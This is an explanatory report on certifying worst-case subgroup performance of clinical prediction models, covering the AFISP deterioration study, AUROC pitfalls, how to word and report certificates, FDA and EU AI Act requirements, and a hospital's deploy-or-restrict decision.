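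Part of that conclusion rests on a comparison with qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA in the model's worst subgroups of every size, meaning those where its loss is highest. But its performance relative to qSOFA may be worse in other subgroups. To show that the model is at least as good as qSOFA in every large subgroup, a reviewer would have to rank patients by the difference between the model's loss and qSOFA's.

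A better test of prediction would use a model that many hospitals already run, such as the sepsis model sold by the health records company Epic. Namkoong and colleagues note that hundreds of hospitals use it and that it has performed substantially worse than the company claimed. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) report that later analysis found it does worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses are more common. An evaluator could compute the model's curve at one hospital, fix α in advance and count how many of the other hospitals stay within the worst-case loss. No one appears to have published such a study.

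### A crossing point for a ranking score

The 2024 study, whose authors include Food and Drug Administration staff, is the only one of the four that sets a limit and reports where the model fails to meet it. Subbaswamy and colleagues call their procedure the Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities (AFISP). The 60,998 stays came from five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. The deterioration model imitates an alert system that has reduced deaths at 19 hospitals, but they built their own version as an illustration, so their results do not apply to the original.

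The evaluation used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorated above a random one who did not. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The model scored 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of stays. The minimum acceptable score was 0.944, the score of a baseline model. The worst subgroup's score fell below this limit when the subgroup shrank to about 10% of stays.

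The formal guarantee does not apply to this result, even though the result resembles one for a threshold proportion of about 10%. AFISP selects the 10% of stays with the highest expected loss and then calculates the AUROC within them. Some other 10% could have a lower AUROC, because the subset with the highest expected loss need not be the one the model ranks worst.

AUROC also compares pairs of patients, so the AUROC of a combined group is not an average of the AUROCs of its parts. Suppose a model gives healthy patients a score of 0.1 and sick ones 0.2 in one ward, and 0.3 and 0.4 in another. Each ward has a perfect AUROC of 1. If all four groups of patients are the same size, the combined AUROC is only 0.75, because the first ward's sick patients score below the second ward's healthy ones. With an average loss, a combined group can never do worse than its worst part.

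A model's overall AUROC can also be higher than its AUROC in every subgroup. Suppose 10% of patients are sick in one ward and 90% in another of the same size. A model that scores patients at random within each ward, but always scores patients in the second ward higher, has an AUROC of 0.5 in each ward and 0.90 for the two together. A high overall AUROC can therefore come largely from separating groups with many sick patients from groups with few.

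Many of the 13 badly served groups that AFISP described consist of patients with serious conditions, such as sepsis or acute respiratory failure. Patients who are all very ill are harder to rank by risk, so even a model with accurate risk estimates may have a lower AUROC among them. A hospital that wants the guarantee could instead test missed cases and false alarms separately, since both are average losses.

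All 13 groups are smaller than the crossing point. The largest, patients transferred from a nursing facility, has 3,035 members, or about 5% of the total. The worst 10% combines several of these groups. In the earlier hospital example, the threshold was also far larger than the one failing cell.

The evidence for some of these groups is weaker than reported. Subbaswamy and colleagues give p-values below 0.0001 for all 13, meaning that scores this low would almost never occur by chance if the true AUROC met the limit. But for the 422 patients with a nonspecific lung disease and no infection, the AUROC is 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 0.95. That interval includes the limit of 0.944 and corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.03, before any correction for testing many groups. The reported p-values seem to come from treating 100 resamples of the same patients as independent evidence. The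 groups with the lowest scores are far enough below the limit that this doesn't matter.

To improve performance in the worst group, Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with more of that group's records from other hospitals in the network, keeping the rest of the training data the same. Adding 2,000 such records raised the group's AUROC to about the level of many of the other 12 groups and also improved the overall AUROC. They have not shown that the same groups would be found, or that the same remedy would work, outside the Johns Hopkins network.

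### Later applications

Few later studies use the method to evaluate a finished model, although more research on training now uses its definition of a subgroup. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, train patient survival models to perform well on the worst-performing subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data. They judge the results by the worst-performing group and do not calculate a threshold proportion.

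Their main concern is that corrupted records often have high losses, so robust training concentrates on them. For losses that are summed over individual cases, their method first discards a small share of the data with the highest losses, then finds the worst subgroup in what remains. Corrupted records can also distort an evaluation. If faulty equipment at one clinic corrupts 1% of the records, so that every prediction there counts as wrong, and Z includes the clinic, those records alone contribute 0.20 to W_5%. Correcting the records is safer than discarding the highest losses, which might also remove the patients whom the model serves worst and so make the certificate false.

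*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) examines pretrained models for tabular data. In a simulation, two large groups made up 90% of the training data and two small groups the other 10%. The model TabPFN had an average accuracy of about 66% across the four groups but about 31% in the worst one. The researchers knew which group each simulated case belonged to, so they did not need to set a minimum group proportion to find the failure.

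No published study appears to report a threshold proportion for a language model. The closest work breaks results down by subject. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system in which several language models discuss a question and then either answer or defer. The researchers set its safety rule on pooled data and found that the intended safety did not always hold within each subject. On law questions and three reasoning tasks, only 71–81% of the answers it gave were right. Because the groups were defined by subject, a weakness that cuts across subjects could still go unnoticed.

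*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) covers 19 language model benchmarks and five model families. It introduces a score for how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark's subject areas. On benchmarks with low scores, the overall result was more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model is. Removing questions from overrepresented areas changed the overall results substantially on those benchmarks but not on the more even ones. A low score can be a reason to distrust an average, but the score does not limit how large the loss could be in any group of questions.

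Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study language model agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools after failing at a task. A revision may fix those failures but break tasks the agent used to handle. Their main rule limits the average change on these previously successful tasks, but an average change of 0.01 still allows performance to fall by 0.20 on 5% of them. An alternative rule uses evidence about each revision's losses on those tasks, which helps when the remaining gains are too small to offset the largest change the main rule allows. An evaluator could apply a worst-case subgroup test to the same losses to check whether they fall mainly on one kind of task.

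For a language model, α* would also be more meaningful if it were calculated on a sample of real requests instead of a benchmark. Benchmark makers decide how many questions to write on each subject, so 5% of a benchmark may correspond to a much larger or smaller share of what people ask. Attributes such as language, subject and prompt length could define the subgroups.

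## Explaining a certificate to people who must decide

A doctor, hospital manager or regulator who has to act on a certificate may never have seen a robustness curve. They need a sentence that is both short and correct. In general terms, it is that any group that the listed attributes can pick out, and that makes up at least 23% of the test cases, has an average loss no higher than 0.25. For the four-cell hospital, a plainer version would be:

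If a group of patients defined by age band and home makes up at least 23% of the test cases, the model misdiagnoses on average at most one in four of the patients in that group.

The exact threshold is slightly above 22.9%, and rounding up is safer. The worst-case loss is 0.2496 at 23% but 0.257 at 22%, so rounding down would make the sentence false. The sentence also assumes that the error rates are known. If the hospital had estimated them from 10,000 records, the certified proportion would be about 25.1%, and the hospital should write 26% and add "with 95% confidence".

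Writing the limit as "one in four" helps readers distinguish it from the 23%, because two percentages in one sentence are easy to confuse. The words "by age band and home" are clumsy but necessary, because the limit does not hold for groups chosen patient by patient. The model misdiagnoses 99 of 1,000 patients, and a group of 230 that included all 99 would have an error rate of 43%.

### What the 23% does not mean

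The 23% threshold is the size a group must reach before the guarantee applies, but many readers will assume it means that the model serves 23% of patients badly. Only older rural patients, who are 5% of the total, have an error rate above the limit, and the model misdiagnoses 9.9% of all patients. The threshold is higher than both figures because a group can combine older rural patients with other patients.

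The certificate also doesn't show that the other 77% are safe. None of them belongs to a cell with an error rate above the limit, but the model still misdiagnoses 5.4% of them, and they account for 42% of all its wrong diagnoses. Those errors may also be concentrated on a few people. For example, the model misdiagnoses 4% of younger city patients, who are half of the total. Those errors could all come from a rare disease that affects 2% of all patients and that the model gets wrong every time.

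The guarantee covers average error, so a model can meet it and still serve some members of a large group badly. Older patients make up 35% of all patients and have an error rate of 14%, well within the limit, but the rate is 50% among those who live in the countryside. A doctor treating a 70-year-old from a village should use the 50% rate and ignore the certificate.

The 23% threshold is not a probability. A patient's chance of a wrong diagnosis is between 4% and 50%, depending on the cell. The chance that the test issues a false certificate is at most 5%, if the hospital used 95% confidence and the statistical assumptions hold. Neither number depends on the threshold. The hospital also can't use the threshold to estimate how likely it is that most of its patients will one day come from the countryside.

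A group smaller than the 23% threshold can still have an acceptable error rate, though some readers will assume that every such group fails. Younger country patients are only 15% of the total, and their error rate of 20% is acceptable. Any group of city patients, however small, has an error rate of at most 8%. Of the 15 groups formed from whole cells, only the older country patients and the country patients as a whole exceed the limit. The certificate gives no guarantee for groups below 23%, so the hospital has to check the group it cares about.

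A lower threshold is better, though people used to accuracy scores may expect the opposite. A threshold of 5% covers every group with at least 5% of the patients, while a threshold of 50% covers only groups with at least half of them. The best possible result is 0. If the model's overall average is unacceptable, the hospital should write "no certificate", because readers could mistake a blank or a 0 for a perfect result.

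### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only groups that can be defined using the listed attributes, so it can miss a large group. Suppose a quarter of the patients in each of the hospital's cells need an interpreter. Most of the model's errors could fall on these patients, giving them an error rate of about 35%, without changing any number in the four-cell table. Their share of patients would be above the threshold, and their error rate would be well above the limit. The certificate would still be correct, because the hospital did not list language among the attributes.

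The certificate does not cover people who are missing from the test data either. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that performs very poorly on patients with HIV. If the evaluation data contain few or no such patients, the method cannot find the problem. Adding HIV status to the list of attributes would not help, because there would be too few cases to learn from. A long list of attributes can therefore mislead a reader into assuming that the hospital tested the model on people with every combination of them.

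The certificate also assumes that the link between the attributes and the model's errors stays the same. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model's error rate among younger city patients rises from 4% to 30%. Half of all patients are now in a group with an unacceptable error rate, although the mix of patients has not changed. The 1/α rule does not cover this.

A certificate's second sentence should therefore state what the certificate excludes. For the hospital, this could be: "We did not test groups defined by anything other than age and home, and the result may not hold if we change equipment or how we record diagnoses."

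### Is the measure easy to explain?

Li and colleagues write that worst-case subgroup performance has a clear meaning that evaluators can explain to many kinds of people. This is plausible for the measure they are describing, W_α, which is the worst-case loss at a fixed group size. "Among the worst-served fifth of patients, the model is wrong 27.5% of the time" is an ordinary statement about a group of people, although readers may still wonder who is in it.

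The threshold proportion is harder to understand because a reader has to keep the acceptable loss fixed, imagine groups of different sizes, and see that the answer is the smallest size for which a guarantee holds. The result is a percentage of people, but not the percentage who will have any particular outcome. All the misreadings above come from treating it as a more familiar kind of percentage. For a general audience, it may be better to give the worst-case loss at one or two group sizes first and then the threshold.

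Li and colleagues support their claim with the definition itself. Their experiments measure how models perform, not what readers understand, so the claim still needs a test with readers. A hospital could run a small one before it publishes a certificate. It would show the sentence to staff who had no part in the evaluation and ask questions with known answers:

- Does the guarantee apply to a group with 30% of the patients?
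- Must the model do badly on a group with 10%?
- Is a threshold of 10% better or worse than one of 40%?
- Does the guarantee cover people who need an interpreter?

Testing the wording on even a few readers would be useful. If one reader in five misunderstands it in a particular way, a test with ten readers has an 89% chance of including at least one who does. Such a test can reveal bad wording, but it is too small to show that a wording is good.

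### A short form for reporting the result

A threshold means almost nothing without the conditions used to calculate it. Hait shows this with an old dataset on ten patients who took two sleeping drugs. One drug appeared to be better, and Hait calculated how far the assumptions would have to be wrong to overturn that finding. The answer was 3.33 units when a unit was a quarter of an hour of sleep, and about 1.72 when it was half an hour, although the data were the same. Similarly, the hospital's threshold falls from 22.9% to 15% if the acceptable error rate rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

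The conditions fit on one page. The form below assumes that the hospital tested 10,000 patients and that its estimates equal the true error rates.

| Item | Hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version tested, including any settings that change its answers |
| Subgroup attributes Z | Age at visit (under 65, or 65 and over); home address (city or countryside) |
| Acceptable loss ℓ̄ | One wrong diagnosis in four; the board set this before the test |
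| Threshold α* | Estimate 23%; certified with 95% confidence: 26% |
| Robustness curve | Error rate in the worst 5%: 50%; worst 10%: 35%; worst 20%: 27.5%; worst 50%: 15.8%; everyone: 9.9% |
| Data | 10,000 patients of this hospital, one record each, none used in training; dates of the visits |
| Worst subgroup | Mostly people who live in the countryside; those aged 65 and over fare worst |

The attributes need definitions because the same word can mean different things in different records. In its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, the FDA gives the example of "sex", which one organization may record as sex at birth and another as self-reported sex. For the hospital, someone has to decide whether a suburb counts as the countryside. A clinic that defines the countryside differently can't apply the certificate to its own patients.

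The acceptable loss should be in units that readers use in their work, such as wrong diagnoses. The form should also record when the hospital chose the limit. If researchers did not fix a requirement in advance, Hait recommends writing "not prespecified" and reporting the results without a pass-or-fail verdict. An evaluator who picked the limit after seeing the curve should do the same.

The form includes the whole curve for readers whose needs differ from the hospital's. A clinic with mostly older rural patients would care about the 50% at the left end, which readers can't see from the threshold alone. If there is room, a table of error rates for named groups is even more useful, because readers can look up their own patients.

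If the evaluator used regression to find the worst subgroup, the form should also name the regression methods tried, because a poor method can make the certificate too optimistic.

### Describing the people in the worst subgroup

The last row of the form is the most useful to someone who has to act. It is easy to fill in for the hospital, because the rule "lives in the countryside" covers most of the worst 23%. With 91 attributes, as in the 2024 deterioration study by Subbaswamy and colleagues, nobody can describe the worst subgroup by looking at it.

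To describe the worst tenth of stays, the study used SIRUS, an algorithm that builds many decision trees and extracts short if-then rules from them. SIRUS keeps only rules that occur in at least a set share of the trees (2.2% in this study), so the list is less likely to change when someone repeats the analysis. Nine of the 13 groups it found combined two or more attributes, and checking one attribute at a time would have missed those combinations.

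Short rules only approximate the worst-case group. When Subbaswamy and colleagues set SIRUS to catch 80% of the stays in the worst tenth, it excluded about 86% of the others. Out of 1,000 stays, it would flag 80 of the 100 in the worst tenth, along with about 123 of the other 900. Around 60% of the flagged stays would be outside the worst tenth. Some of these may also have high expected losses, so not all are false alarms in practice. But before warning anyone about a group that a rule describes, an evaluator should measure the model's performance in that group, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did.

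The list also needs editing. One of the 13 groups is the 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure, and another is the 1,095 of them without bronchitis. The model's score is the same in both, so a doctor needs to see only one. Sometimes no short rule fits the worst subgroup. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the curve can still show that a badly served group exists. The evaluator should then state on the form that they could not describe it.

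Readers can also misread percentages. In a hypothetical example from the same study, Black female patients under 18 make up 8% of all patients but 60% of the worst subgroup, which contains a tenth of all patients. A hurried reader might mistake the 60% for an error rate. It means that 6% of all patients are both in this group and in the worst subgroup, which is three quarters of the group. The form should give a group's error rate and its share of all patients, and leave out its share of the worst subgroup unless a reader needs it.

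The hospital could use the kind of "warning label" that Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed in 2021, for example: "In our test, the model was wrong for 250 of 500 rural patients aged 65 or over. Do not rely on it alone for these patients."

A label like this works only if staff know the relevant facts when they use the model. They know a patient's age and address on arrival but may not yet know whether the patient has sepsis, so a warning about sepsis patients could come too late. Some warnings should go instead to the manager who buys the model. The sepsis model from the 2021 paper is likely to do worse at hospitals that order a certain laboratory test for almost everyone, and a manager can check how often the hospital orders that test before installing the model. For warnings about individual patients, the FDA's draft suggests that manufacturers can put information on the screen or send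 alerts, in addition to the printed labeling. That seems better than relying on a doctor to remember a document.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's draft recommends that labeling explain a device's performance across important subgroups. It lists patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity, as well as geographic sites and data collection equipment. All performance estimates should come with confidence intervals. If users can choose between settings that trade missed cases against false alarms, the labeling should give subgroup results for each setting, where applicable. A minimum subgroup size calculated at one setting would not cover the others.

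Several other items in the draft match the form above, including the source of the test data, the study sites, the sample size and any performance criteria the developer fixed in advance. The draft also asks for all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning, such as training data with only a few patients who have a rare form of a disease. It recommends a format and reading level that suit the intended user.

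These recommendations are nonbinding, and the draft was not yet final in autumn 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA made finishing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027.

Petrick and colleagues explain that the FDA mostly uses subgroup results in a device's labeling, but that these results can become critical to the agency's decision if a developer makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup. A developer who advertised a certificate would arguably be making a claim about every large group, and should expect questions about how well the data support that claim.

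The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Article 13 concerns the information a provider gives to organizations that use its system. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, this includes, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. According to the Commission's *Annex 4* page, the technical documentation must cover the system's accuracy for such people or groups as well as its expected overall accuracy.

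Neither clause sets a minimum group size or a level of confidence, so providers can largely choose which groups to report. The duties in Article 13 do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed parts of the Act, so older copies may be out of date. The European Commission's *Article 13* page marks amended passages in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

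A threshold proportion alone would not satisfy either regulator, because both want results for identifiable groups, but it could show whether the list of named groups has missed something. If every named group is within the limit but the certificate covers only subgroups of 40% or more, the model probably has a problem with some combination of attributes, and the provider should look for it before publishing the list.

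### Deploy, restrict or collect more data

Suppose the hospital's board decides in advance that the model must have an error rate of at most one in four in any group with at least 20% of the patients. It chose 20% because that is the share who live in the countryside. The hospital then tests the model on 1,000 patients, with these results:

| Patients | Number tested | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate | 95% interval |
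|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 800 | 44 | 5.5% | 4–7% |
| Country, under 65 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 14–26% |
| Country, 65 and over | 50 | 25 | 50% | 36–64% |
| All country patients | 200 | 55 | 27.5% | 21–34% |

With this many records, the hospital can certify only groups of about 30% or more, so the model has not met the requirement. It has not clearly failed either. The country patients are the worst 20%, and the interval for their error rate runs from below the limit to above it. The hospital should collect more data on these patients.

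To narrow that interval to 2.5 percentage points on either side, the hospital would need about 1,225 country patients. If it tested patients as they arrived, it would need more than 6,000 records to get that many. It could instead add about 1,000 country patients to the 200 it already has, then give all the country patients less weight so that they still count as 20% of the population. This takes far fewer records because the hospital adds only the patients it is unsure about.

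The hospital can start using the model for city patients now, as long as staff know that the approval is for those patients only. The model's error rate in the city is 5.5%, and it is no more than 8% in either age band. In the earlier comparison, doctors working alone misdiagnosed 9.5% of city patients, so using the model would avoid about 32 wrong diagnoses among 800 city patients.

Now suppose the hospital has tested 2,000 country patients, and the model misdiagnosed 550 of them. The error rate is still 27.5%, but the interval is now 25.5% to 29.5%, entirely above the limit, so the model fails the board's requirement. A manager who sees only the word "fail" might send all country patients back to the doctors. That would be a mistake, given the earlier error rates for the doctors and the older model.

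| Option for 2,000 country patients | Wrong, under 65 | Wrong, 65 and over | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 300 | 250 | 550 | 27.5% |
| Doctors alone | 360 | 280 | 640 | 32% |
| Older model | 300 | 200 | 500 | 25% |

Going back to the doctors would add 90 wrong diagnoses. The threshold compares the model with a fixed limit, so it cannot show whether the alternative is better. Of the options in the table, the older model is the best for country patients. If the hospital used it for them and the new model for everyone else, the threshold for the combined system would be exactly 20%. This just meets the board's requirement but leaves no room for sampling error, so a new test would probably not certify it. The older model still misdiagnoses 40% of older country patients, so the hospital would need to keep the warning label and collect training data from this group.

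The table leaves out the option hospitals use most often, in which a doctor sees the model's answer and then decides. The doctor might catch many of the model's errors or trust it too much, and the hospital can't tell which from the separate error rates. Petrick and colleagues describe studies in which doctors read the same kinds of images with and without a model's help. The FDA generally requires an evaluation with real users when a clinician must interpret the device's output. If the hospital did such a study with enough older rural patients, it could calculate the threshold for doctors and model working together, which is closer to what patients would experience.

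The board should also decide at the start what would trigger a new test, such as a new scanner or a new rural clinic. Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend repeating the search for badly served groups as data arrive from sites that use the model, because some groups may have been absent or too small to detect in the original test.
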